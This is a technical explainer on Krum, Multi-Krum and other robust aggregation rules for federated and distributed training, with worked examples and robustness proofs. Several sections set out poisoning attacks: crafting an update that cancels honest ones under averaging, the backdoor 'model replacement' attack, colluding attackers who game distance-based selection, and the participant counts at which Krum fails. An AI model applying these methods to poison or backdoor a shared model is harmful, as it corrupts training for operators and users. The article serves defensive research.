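# Krum and other distance-based aggregation rules: what they catch and what passes them

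## What can a malicious participant do to a jointly trained model?

Krum is a rule for combining contributions from many machines that train one machine-learning model together, when some of those machines may be faulty or hostile. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), after showing that a single misbehaving machine can make the usual method, averaging, fail. Krum measures the distances between contributions and keeps one that has many close neighbours.

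Joint training happens in two main settings. In a data centre, engineers spread one large dataset over many machines to save time. In federated learning, the data stay on the devices or in the organisations that produced them, which share only the results of their computations. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term with phones in mind, since people's photos and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its "Hey Siri" recogniser.

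Some recent projects let anyone with suitable hardware join training. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that participants trained over the internet without needing permission to join. *Agora* (2026) describes another such system.

### One training round

Here, a model is a list of d numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some data. The gradient is a list of d slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient.

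With n machines, here called participants, one round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters to the participants.
2. Each participant computes an update on its own data and sends it back.
3. The server turns the n updates into a single vector, using some aggregation rule F.
4. The server takes a step along that vector and starts the next round.

In symbols, if $x_t$ holds the parameters in round t, $V_1,\dots,V_n$ are the updates and $\gamma_t$ is the step size, then

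$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1,\dots,V_n).$$

The equation applies when the updates are gradients. In McMahan and colleagues' Federated Averaging, each participant instead takes several steps on its own copy of the model and sends the resulting change, and the server adds the combined change to its parameters. In both cases the standard F is an average, often weighted by how much data each participant holds. Avent and colleagues estimate that a phone deployment typically selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds.

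### Noise, distance and whose data

A participant usually computes its gradient on a small random sample of its data (a mini-batch), so the result is an estimate of the true gradient g, and its random error is called stochastic noise. Blanchard and colleagues model honest updates as independent draws from one distribution with mean g. The standard deviation of a single coordinate is denoted σ.

The Euclidean distance between two updates is the square root of the sum of their squared coordinate differences. An honest update lies at a mean squared distance of dσ² from g, called the honest spread below. Two honest updates lie at a mean squared distance of 2dσ² from each other, because both carry noise. Because of the factor d, small errors in many coordinates add up to a large distance. In a small model with a million parameters and σ = 0.01, an honest update is about 10 units from the true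 gradient and about 14 from another honest update, although no single coordinate is off by much. Larger mini-batches reduce these distances, since averaging over b examples divides σ by √b.

All of this assumes that every participant samples from the same distribution. Engineers can arrange that in a data centre by shuffling the data, but not on phones, where one person's photos do not represent everyone's. McMahan and colleagues warn that the loss on one participant's data may then be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss. Honest updates then differ because the participants' data differ, not only because of noise, and bigger mini-batches do not remove that difference.

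In federated learning, the server also cannot look at the training data, which would be the most obvious check. In some deployments it cannot see individual updates either, because they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects privacy by showing the server only the combined result. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the server then cannot spot an anomalous contribution or trace it to its sender. The server also needs to see individual updates to use a rule that compares them, such as Krum.

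### The attacker

The standard threat model comes from distributed computing, where engineers call a machine "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way. The server is reliable, but up to f of the n participants are malicious in this sense. Each may send any vector, change its behaviour from round to round, and coordinate with the others. The operator chooses f as the number of malicious participants to prepare for, and the actual number may differ.

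A participant can be Byzantine without intending harm. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) includes participants that disrupt training inadvertently, which can happen when a process stalls or a sample is corrupted. A defence that holds against arbitrary vectors also protects against these accidents.

An attacker can control participants by registering fake ones or breaking into real ones. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, allow both but assume the attacker controls less than half of the participants, since manipulation would be easy with a majority. A weaker attacker can only tamper with the data that the training software reads, for example by swapping labels. This data poisoning also alters the update, so it is a special case of sending a chosen vector, but the attacker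 has much less control over the vector.

What an attacker can do also depends on how much it knows. An attacker with full knowledge sees every honest update before choosing what to send, while one with partial knowledge sees only the data and updates on the machines it controls. Blanchard and colleagues assume full knowledge, which is the right assumption for a guarantee because whatever holds against the better-informed attacker also holds against the other. Fang and colleagues use full knowledge to estimate an upper bound on the damage, but concede that it has limited applicability in practice. The difference can be smaller than it sounds, though. If the data are identical across machines, an attacker with a handful of them can run the honest computation and estimate both g and σ fairly well.

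Attacks also differ in whether they use knowledge of the aggregation rule. *XFED* (2026) calls those that do aggregation-targeted and those that work without it aggregation-agnostic. Operators cannot count on keeping the rule secret, and some may publish it to win participants' trust.

Attackers have two different aims. An untargeted attack degrades the model's overall performance, measured by test accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the model labels correctly. Even a small drop can matter. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the case of an operator whose model reaches about 80% where 85% was attainable. Without a reliable benchmark for the task, the operator will assume that 80% is the best the model can do.

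A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger. Test accuracy doesn't change, so an operator who checks nothing else won't notice the attack. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or something that occurs naturally, as when Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained image classifiers to label green cars as birds. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label.

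### Why averaging fails

Blanchard and colleagues prove that no weighted average survives even one malicious participant. Suppose the server computes $F = \lambda_1 V_1 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n$ with fixed non-zero weights, and the attacker controls participant n and would like the result to be some vector U. The attacker sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

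Substituting this into F cancels the honest terms and leaves F = U. The proof holds for any U, any number of honest participants and any weights, as long as the attacker's own weight is not zero. The server could set that weight to zero only if it knew which participant was the attacker.

In a small example, five participants train a model with two parameters, and each update has weight 1/5. The four honest updates are (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1.0, 2.0), with sum (4, 8) and mean (1, 2). The attacker wants the server to step in the opposite direction, so U = (−1, −2). The formula gives the attacker's update as 5 · (−1, −2) − (4, 8) = (−9, −18). The server adds this to the honest sum to get (−5, −10), then divides by five to get (−1, −2).

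Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can move a result without limit. For the mean of n updates, it is 1/n (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023, *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*), which is the lowest possible value for any estimator.

The proof assumes that the attacker can see the honest updates and subtract them exactly. In practice the attacker doesn't need to see them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that the honest changes to the model roughly cancel out as training converges. In the attack they called model replacement, the attacker trains a model X that contains the backdoor, subtracts the current global model from it, multiplies the difference by a factor large enough to survive the averaging, and sends the result. The new global model is then approximately X. In their experiment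 on CIFAR-10, a standard small-image dataset, the server drew 10 of 100 participants per round and the attacker's factor was 100. One malicious update in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, after which it gradually declined. Accuracy on the main task did not suffer.

Shejwalkar and colleagues think the literature has exaggerated the danger from malicious participants. Research on untargeted attacks commonly assumes that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the participants, but for a keyboard app with a billion installations, even 25% would mean 250 million phones. They put the realistic share of malicious participants at up to 0.1% for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for attackers who break into devices and manipulate updates directly. In their experiments, training with plain averaging still converged at those shares. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%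 under data poisoning and to 82.9% under direct manipulation.

This does not contradict the lemma, which is about a round that includes a malicious participant. If the server draws 50 participants per round and one device in 10,000 is malicious, only about one round in 200 contains a malicious update, and the honest rounds in between can presumably repair much of the damage. Their description of the result as "highly robust" still seems generous, because on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, direct manipulation with 0.01% of devices malicious cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%. They also tested only untargeted attacks, so their results don't show how well the model resists backdoors.

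The reassurance rests on huge populations of phones that are expensive to compromise, so it does not carry over to a run that anyone may join with as many machines as they choose to rent. The open systems do not rely on it. In *Agora*, a gatekeeping component verifies that a joining machine runs an unmodified build of the training software. In *Covenant-72B*, a validator scores updates partly by how much they reduce the loss on small samples of data, and the system rescales updates relative to their median length so that no single one can dominate.

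Rescaling removes the advantage a malicious participant gets from sending a very long update. In the five-participant example, the malicious update (−9, −18) is about nine times as long as a typical honest one. Shrinking it to the median length gives (−1, −2), and the average becomes (0.6, 1.2). The server now steps in the right direction, but only 60% as far as it should, because the malicious update still has full weight in the average and points the opposite way.

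### Honest updates lie near each other

A server needs a way to recognise a malicious update if it is to exclude it entirely rather than just shrink it. One way might be to measure the distances between updates. In the example, the four honest updates are all within 0.6 of each other, while the malicious one is over 22 from each of them.

If m is the mean of the honest updates, a lone attacker among n participants who wants to move the plain average from m to U must send a vector displaced from m by n(U − m), because averaging divides that displacement by n. Honest updates computed on identical data all estimate the same gradient, so they scatter around one point, at distances determined only by the noise. The server doesn't know the gradient g or the noise level σ, but it can compute the distance between every pair of updates without seeing anyone's data. Krum and related rules start from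 those distances.

The idea is weakest against several attackers who settle for a modest shift in each round. By the same arithmetic, if f attackers send the same vector, each needs a displacement of only n/f times (U − m). If they make up a fifth of the participants, that factor is five, however large n is. Such attackers may therefore be able to stay within the spread of honest vectors, which is wide in a model with millions of parameters.

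## How does Krum choose an update?

Before Krum, Blanchard and colleagues considered and rejected a more obvious rule, which adds up each update's squared distances to all the others and keeps the update with the smallest total. An update that is far from all the others gets a large total, so the rule doesn't select it. They rejected the rule because it tolerates only one malicious participant.

### How two colluders defeat the obvious rule

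Write $\bar V$ for the mean of all n updates, also called their barycentre. For any vector U,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|U-V_i\|^2 \;=\; n\,\|U-\bar V\|^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|V_i-\bar V\|^2 .$$

The last sum is the same for every candidate U, so the update with the smallest total is the one nearest the barycentre, which is the plain average of the updates. A single attacker can move that average anywhere.

A lone attacker gains little against a rule that picks the update closest to the barycentre. To move the barycentre far away, the attacker must send a remote vector. That vector then lies about n − 1 times as far from the barycentre as the honest updates do, so the rule picks an honest update. With two attackers, one can send the remote vector and the other can send the resulting barycentre. The second attacker's update is at distance zero from the barycentre, so no honest update can be closer.

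Suppose seven participants train a model with a single parameter. The five honest ones send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two attackers want the server to use −1. One attacker sends −11.1 and the other sends −1. The seven values add up to −7, so their barycentre, or mean, is exactly −1. The total squared distance from −1 to the other values is 122.68, while the best honest candidate, 0.7, has a total of 142.91. The server picks −1 because its total is the smallest, and so steps in the wrong direction. With f attackers, up to f − 1 can send remote vectors while the last sends the barycentre.

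### Krum step by step

The attack works because the remote vector counts in every participant's total. One remedy would be to examine every subset of n − f updates and keep the subset with the smallest diameter. Blanchard and colleagues regard this as more robust against remote vectors, but the number of subsets grows exponentially, reaching about 5 × 10²⁰ with 100 participants and f = 20.

Krum looks at only one group per update, namely that update's nearest neighbours. (The name comes from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) In each round the server does the following:

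1. It computes the squared Euclidean distance between every pair of updates. If a participant has sent nothing, the server uses a vector of zeros in its place.
2. For each update $V_i$, it finds the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. Call this set $N_i$.
3. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the Krum score:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|V_i-V_j\|^2 .$$

4. It outputs the update with the lowest score. If several updates tie, the participant with the smallest identifier wins.

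The five honest values stay the same, but both attackers now send −1. With n = 7 and f = 2, each update has three neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest others | Squared distances | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 | **0.09** |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.14 |
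| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −1 (each of two) | −1, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 + 2.89 + 3.61 | 6.50 |

Krum outputs 0.9. The honest mean is 1.02, and the plain average of all seven is 0.44, less than half of that.

The barycentre attack fails too. If the attackers send −11.1 and −1, the honest updates keep the scores in the table, because none of them has a malicious update among its three nearest neighbours. The update at −1 scores 10.50, the one at −11.1 scores 385.25, and Krum again outputs 0.9.

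### Why far neighbours don't count, and why 2f + 2 must be less than n

If no more than f participants are malicious, they can't raise an honest update's score. Each honest update has at least n − f − 1 other honest updates to compare with, and its score uses only its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, so there are always enough honest updates to fill the list. Malicious updates that are far away don't enter the list. Those that are close can enter it, but only by displacing a more distant neighbour, which lowers the honest update's score.

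For any malicious update, at most f − 1 others are also malicious. Even if they are all identical, and so add nothing to each other's scores, at least n − 2f − 1 of its neighbours are honest, and it has to be close to those to be chosen. In the example, each malicious update's neighbours were the other malicious update, at distance zero, and two honest updates, which accounted for its entire score of 6.50.

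This protection disappears when there are too few participants. With n = 5 and f = 2, each update has one neighbour. If two attackers send the same vector, both score zero, and Krum selects that vector however far it is from the others. The same attack works whenever n is 2f + 1 or less. Blanchard and colleagues require 2f + 2 < n, or at least 2f + 3 participants, so the example with seven is the smallest possible for f = 2. This is one more participant than is needed to block the attack, since at n = 2f + 2 a malicious update would already need one honest neighbour. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the bound could be relaxed.

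El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, explain the "−2" as a safety margin. An honest participant has at least n − f − 1 honest others, but its neighbourhood contains only the n − f − 2 nearest updates, so at least one honest update always lies outside it. Any malicious neighbour is therefore no farther away than that honest update.

Other papers count one more neighbour than the original Krum. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) discards only the f farthest vectors instead of f + 1, and proves a form of robustness for this variant whenever f < n/2. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* makes the same change. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) counts the n − f nearest points including the update itself, which leaves n − f − 1 others. The extra neighbour can change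 the result. With four neighbours instead of three, 0.9 scores 0.34 and 1.0 scores 0.27 in the example, so Krum outputs 1.0.

Krum does not guarantee that the update it chooses is honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they write that Krum ensures a step based on a correctly behaving participant's gradient. In their proof, Blanchard and colleagues treat a malicious winner as the difficult case, and show only that it cannot be far from the true gradient relative to the spread of the honest updates.

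### Multi-Krum

Krum discards n − 1 updates in every round, and most of them are usually honest. The mean squared distance to g is dσ² for a single honest update and dσ²/k for the average of k honest updates, so Krum loses the accuracy that averaging would give. In the earlier million-parameter model, averaging 100 honest updates would shrink the distance from about 10 units to about 1. The one-parameter example makes Krum look better than it is because 0.9 happens to lie near the middle. If the noise in different coordinates is roughly independent, the honest scores in a large model are all nearly equal, and the update Krum picks is hardly better than an honest update drawn at random.

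According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Krum may need up to n times as many steps as averaging when nobody attacks. A reviewer had already raised this objection in NIPS's published reviews of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the Krum paper. The reviewer voted against the paper, noting that Krum lagged far behind averaging without an attack and showed its strength only once a third of the participants were malicious. The objection is fair for a data centre whose machines occasionally fail, but less so for an open system, where a single attacker can take over the average.

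Multi-Krum recovers part of the loss by averaging m updates instead of keeping one. It exists in two versions.

Blanchard and colleagues' preprint also describes repeated selection. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and runs Krum again on the remaining updates until it has m winners to average. They require n − m > 2f + 2, because each round may remove an honest update and leave all the malicious ones. The example with seven participants fails this condition. If the server selected three winners anyway, it would pick 0.9, then 1.0 (which ties with 1.1 and wins if its sender has the smaller identifier). Five updates would then remain, each scored against only its nearest neighbour. The two attackers' updates at −1 would each score zero, so the third winner would be −1 and the average of the three would be 0.3.

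In the one-pass version, the server computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, m = 3 gives the average of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which is 1.0, and m = 5 gives the honest mean, 1.02. Repeated selection takes m times as much computation, but the preprint mentions the one-pass version only as an alternative whose resilience was still unproven. "Multi-Krum" has since come to usually mean the one-pass version. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use it with m = n − f − 2, and Bareilles and colleagues define Multi-Krum this way. So does Flower, a software library for federated learning, in its *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*.

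Multi-Krum ranges from Krum at m = 1 to plain averaging at m = n, as Gillespie (2026) points out in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*. If m exceeds the number of honest updates, the average must include a malicious one, as in the example, where m = 6 gives 0.68. Bareilles and colleagues cite a number of papers that favor Multi-Krum over Krum in practice, and several comparisons in which it was both more robust and faster to train.

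### What the server must compute

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of updates, and each distance takes about d subtractions and squarings, so computing all the distances takes on the order of n²d operations. The preprint adds a term for sorting the distances, which gives n²(d + log n). Blanchard and colleagues leave that term out of their *Brief Announcement* of the same result because d is much larger than log n in any real model.

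For 100 participants there are 4,950 pairs, so Krum handles about 50 times as many numbers as averaging does. The extra computation is noticeable but not prohibitive, and it grows only in proportion to the size of the model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast this with standard outlier detection, which mostly relies on principal component analysis (finding the directions in which the data vary most). That computation grows at least with the square of d, the number of parameters, which rules it out for a model with a billion parameters.

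Memory can be a bigger problem. A server that averages can add each update to a running sum and then delete it. Krum's scores depend on all the updates together, so the server must keep every update until the last one arrives. With 100 participants, a billion parameters and four bytes per parameter, that is 400 gigabytes. Keeping only the updates selected so far can change the final selection. Gillespie gives an example with six vectors in which running Multi-Krum on the first five, then on the selected vectors and the sixth, selects a different set from running it on all six at once.

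Gillespie also proves that the output is discontinuous. When two updates have almost equal scores, a tiny change in one of them can make the output jump from one vector to the other. This hardly matters on a single server, but if several machines run the rule in parallel and need to agree, rounding differences can leave them with different models. Gillespie's design uses integer arithmetic to prevent this.

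### What the server must know

Krum also needs a value for f, but the number of malicious participants is unknown. One of the NIPS reviewers called the paper's experimental setting of m = n − f a "strongly omniscient choice". *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019) describes f as a contract between the designer of the rule and its user, and treats finding a good value as a separate problem. It suggests f = 0.01n for a data centre in which about 1% of machines fail each day. Past failure rates are useful for estimating accidental faults, but not for estimating how many machines an attacker will control. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum with an estimate of f that may differ from the true number.

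Random sampling makes f harder to guess. Li and colleagues had all participants take part in every round of their experiments, because a random subset can by chance contain more malicious updates than the rule allows. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten participants per round, a round will contain two malicious updates on average. With ten updates, Krum permits an f of at most three, but about 12% of rounds will contain four or more malicious updates.

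Finally, Krum cannot run under secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In the example, the server can compute the average of 0.44 from the sum of 3.1, but it cannot determine whether two participants sent −1 or all seven sent about 0.44. It therefore cannot compute any of the 21 pairwise distances that Krum needs.

An operator who wants to use Krum therefore has to give up this protection or replace it with something more elaborate. A cryptographic protocol could in principle reveal the distances while hiding the updates, but it would need extra work for every pair of updates, and the distances would still reveal something about the participants' data. Companies that train a model together under contract may be willing to show a server their updates. Showing them is much harder to justify for a phone keyboard, where the updates derive from private messages.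 Removing the central server doesn't solve this by itself. Gillespie's design removes it by copying every update to every participating machine, so more parties see each update.

### Medians and trimmed means

Experiments often include three other rules alongside Krum. The geometric median is the vector with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the updates, and it need not be one of them. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean discards the τ largest and τ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where τ is at least f.

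With a single parameter, both medians are the ordinary median, which is 0.9 in the example. The trimmed mean with τ = 2 drops the two malicious values along with 1.1 and 1.4, and gives 0.87. The geometric median compares whole vectors, as Krum does. The coordinate-wise rules never compute a distance between updates, so a participant whose value they discard for one parameter can still influence another. Like Krum, all three normally need the individual updates, so they conflict with secure aggregation in the same way.

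## What has been proved about Krum, and under which conditions?

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's output is, on average, close to the true gradient g if the honest updates are accurate enough. Their theorem assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution with mean g, that at most f of the n participants are malicious, and that 2f + 2 < n. Later papers prove stronger bounds under weaker assumptions. In all of them, the bound on Krum's error grows with the differences between honest updates.

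### The original guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues call their property (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let F be the output of an aggregation rule and V an honest update. The rule has the property, for some angle α below 90 degrees, if two conditions hold whatever the f malicious participants send:

1. The expected output points roughly the same way as the gradient:

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0 .$$

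2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the moment $\mathbb{E}\|F\|^r$ is at most a linear combination of products $\mathbb{E}\|V\|^{r_1}\,\mathbb{E}\|V\|^{r_2}\cdots$ whose exponents add up to r.

Under the first condition, a small step against F lowers the loss on average. The average is over the random choice of training examples, so F may point in a wrong direction in any single round. The second condition limits how much the length of F can vary, because a rule that is right on average could still throw the model far off with an occasional huge step.

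The theorem for Krum bounds the distance between its expected output and g:

$$\|\mathbb{E}F-g\| \;\le\; \eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma, \qquad \eta(n,f)=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)} .$$

Here √d·σ is the typical distance of an honest update from g. If η·√d·σ is less than ‖g‖, Krum is (α, f)-resilient with sin α = η·√d·σ/‖g‖. For example, if ‖g‖ is twice η·√d·σ, then sin α is 0.5 and the expected output lies within 30 degrees of g.

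This condition is demanding. For n = 51 and f = 12, the fraction is (444 + 5,472)/25 = 236.64. Adding n − f = 39 and doubling gives 551.28, and the square root of that, η, is about 23.5. The gradient must therefore be more than 23 times as long as the typical noise. In the earlier million-parameter model, where the typical noise is 10 units long, the gradient would have to be longer than 235 units. Because the noise falls only with the square root of the batch size, a gradient 10 units long would meet the condition only with batches about 550 times as large.

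### How the proof works

When Krum picks a malicious update B, the proof bounds B's distance from the honest updates as follows:

1. B won, so its score is no higher than that of any honest update $V_i$. The squared distances from B to its honest neighbours therefore add up to at most $V_i$'s score.
2. Some of $V_i$'s neighbours are honest. Their squared distances from $V_i$ are distances between honest updates, which average 2dσ².
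3. Other neighbours of $V_i$ may be malicious, but the safety margin in Krum's score ensures that none is farther from $V_i$ than some honest update outside the neighbourhood.
4. $V_i$'s whole score is therefore bounded by distances between honest updates. Dividing by the number of B's honest neighbours, which the proof takes to be at least n − 2f − 2, bounds the squared distance from B to their average.

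The last step replaces that average with g, which seems to leave a gap. B's neighbours are not a random sample of the honest updates, because a malicious vector on one side of g has the honest updates on that side as its neighbours, and their average is not g even in expectation. A 2023 proof, described below, avoids this step and gets a better constant, so the conclusion does not depend on the step.

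Much of η's size comes from the method of proof. Krum selects only one update in each round, but the proof adds up a separate bound for every update it might have selected. The proof also bounds the distance to one honest update outside the neighbourhood by the sum of the distances to all n − f − 1 of them. As a result, η grows in proportion to n when f is a fixed share of the participants. Even with f = 0, η equals √(2n), about 10 for 51 participants, so adding honest participants makes the condition harder to meet. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether η could be smaller.

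### Why training stops short of a minimum

A second theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which the gradient converges to zero over a training run. The loss must be smooth and never negative, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/t. The gradient must point roughly away from the origin when the parameters are far from it, which keeps them from drifting away indefinitely. Krum must also be (α, f)-resilient at every point. The proof uses no other property of Krum, so it covers any rule with the same resilience.

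Resilience is difficult to guarantee at every point because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum, while the noise in a mini-batch usually doesn't. Individual examples still pull the parameters in different directions. Eventually ‖g‖ falls below η·√d·σ, and malicious participants can then use the noise to bias Krum's choice. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their theorem to mean that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", with a gradient no longer than η·√d·σ. In the million-parameter model, this region includes every point where the gradient is shorter than 235. A model there may be close to a good solution, or on a plateau where it still performs badly.

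Krum's condition is harder to satisfy when participants protect privacy by adding Gaussian noise to their gradients, so that the server learns little about any one training example. This noise stays the same size however small the gradient becomes. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* that no aggregation rule can then satisfy the usual condition on the ratio of noise to gradient, which for Krum is η·√d·σ < ‖g‖. The existing proofs therefore no longer apply, but training may still succeed because the condition is sufficient for resilience, not necessary. They also prove a weaker theorem that requires the condition only where the gradient exceeds some threshold, and training then brings the gradient down to about that threshold. Larger batches reduce the threshold, but its square must still grow at least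 in proportion to the number of parameters.

### A second measure: error relative to honest variance

Later work mostly uses a measure that makes no assumption about how the updates arise. *Fixing by Mixing* defines a rule F as (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and every subset S of n − f of them,

$$\|F(V_1,\dots,V_n)-\bar V_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|V_i-\bar V_S\|^2 ,$$

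where $\bar V_S$ is the mean of the vectors in S. If S is the set of honest updates, the right-hand side is κ times their variance, meaning their mean squared distance from their own mean. The inequality must hold for every S because the server doesn't know which updates are honest.

In the earlier example, the honest participants send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, two attackers send −1, and Krum outputs 0.9. The honest mean is 1.02 and the honest variance is 0.0536, so Krum's squared error of 0.0144 is 0.27 times the variance. The server would receive the same seven numbers if the participants sending −1 were honest and those sending 1.1 and 1.4 were attackers. The honest mean would then be 0.12, and the ratio of squared error to variance would be 0.72. A valid κ must be at least as large as both ratios because the server can't tell which case it is in.

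This ambiguity limits how small κ can be for any rule. Suppose n − f updates are 0 and f are 1. If the updates at 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero and the rule must output 0. But the f updates at 1 might be honest, with f of those at 0 malicious. The honest mean is then f/(n − f) while the rule still outputs 0, so the squared error divided by the variance is f/(n − 2f). No rule can have a κ below this ratio, which is 12/27, or 0.44, for n = 51 and f = 12.

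*Fixing by Mixing* proved the first bound of this kind for Krum, κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is 8.7 for the same n and f. It applies to that paper's variant of Krum, which counts one more neighbour. In the proof, the selected vector's score is no higher than the average honest score, which is bounded by the honest variance. At least n − 2f of the selected vector's n − f nearest points (counting itself) are honest, so it must be close to a good part of the honest group.

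The new measure also gives a much better version of the original guarantee. The mean of the honest updates equals g in expectation, so the expected output of a rule with coefficient κ is within about √κ·√d·σ of g. With κ = 8.7, the guarantee requires the gradient to be about 2.9 times as long as the typical noise, compared with 23.5 times under the 2017 theorem. When f is a fixed share of n, κ doesn't grow with n. So the factor Blanchard and colleagues asked about can be much smaller, at least for this variant.

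*Fixing by Mixing* also proves convergence for any (f, κ)-robust rule. Let G² bound the variance between the participants' full gradients, each computed on all of one participant's data. After T steps with full gradients, the squared length of the gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. If all participants hold the same data, G is zero and the gradient approaches zero as T grows.

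In the same paper's analysis of mini-batches, participants send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients. The theorem gives a floor of 36κG², and the contribution of mini-batch noise falls as 1/√T. To average out this noise, the running average has to cover more steps as training gets longer. The flat region that Blanchard and colleagues found is therefore avoidable if participants send momentum and their data are alike, but the floor remains if their data differ.

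### Bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum

The one-pass version of Multi-Krum had no robustness proof until Bareilles and colleagues published one in February 2026. They define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ for which the rule is robust, so it is possible to judge how tight a proved bound is. An upper bound limits the damage in every case, and a lower bound comes from a specific case in which the damage is that large.

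For Krum, they replace the 6 in the earlier bound with (1 + √2)², about 5.83. With n = 51 and f = 12, this lowers the upper bound from 8.7 to 8.4. For Multi-Krum with m = n − f, the upper bound is

$$\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2 ,$$

which is 1.444 · (0.832 + 0.784 + 0.308)², or 5.3. Averaging only a few updates doesn't improve the bound. With these numbers, it stays at Krum's 8.4 up to m = 26 and falls only from m = 27 onwards.

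The example behind Krum's lower bound needs only two points. Of 51 updates, 25 are at 1 and 26 are at 0, and Krum picks 0 because it has one more update. But 12 of the updates at 0 are malicious, so only 14 of the 39 honest updates are there, and the honest mean is 25/39, or about 0.64. Krum's squared error is therefore 25/14, or about 1.8, times the variance of the honest updates.

Multi-Krum's lower bound uses three groups of updates: 12 honest ones at −1, 27 honest ones at 0, and 12 malicious ones just below 1. The malicious updates are slightly closer to 0 than the honest ones at −1, so their scores are slightly lower. With m = 39, Multi-Krum keeps the malicious updates, discards the 12 honest ones at −1, and outputs about 0.31, while the honest mean is −0.31. The ratio is again 1.8, from the formula 4f/(n − 2f), which requires n > 3f.

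The table gives the proved range of the robustness coefficient for 51 participants. The upper bounds for the last three rules come from *Fixing by Mixing*.

| Rule | f = 1 | f = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0 to 5.9 | 1.8 to 8.4 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 0.08 to 1.5 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Trimmed mean | at most 0.12 | at most 3.9 |
| Geometric median | at most 4.2 | at most 8.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | at most 4.2 | at most 8.3 |

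Bareilles and colleagues emphasise that their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum. This fits the preference for Multi-Krum in practice, but it doesn't prove that Multi-Krum is more robust, because the ranges between the lower and upper bounds overlap for the two rules. With f = 12, the two lower bounds are almost identical. The upper bounds may also be far above the true values. With f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is plain averaging and makes no error, yet the upper-bound formula gives 1.

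In the table, when f = 1, the trimmed mean's coefficient is at most 0.12 and Krum's is at least 1.0, so the trimmed mean is clearly better in the worst case. Krum outputs a single update, which can be far from the mean however few attackers there are. *Fixing by Mixing* shows that averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before running Krum removes this weakness.

### Distance from the geometric median

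*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) proves that Krum has an unbounded approximation ratio for the geometric median of the honest updates, which sounds much worse for Krum than it is. The ratio is the distance from a rule's output to that median, divided by the radius of the smallest ball containing every candidate for the median, one for each subset of n − f updates.

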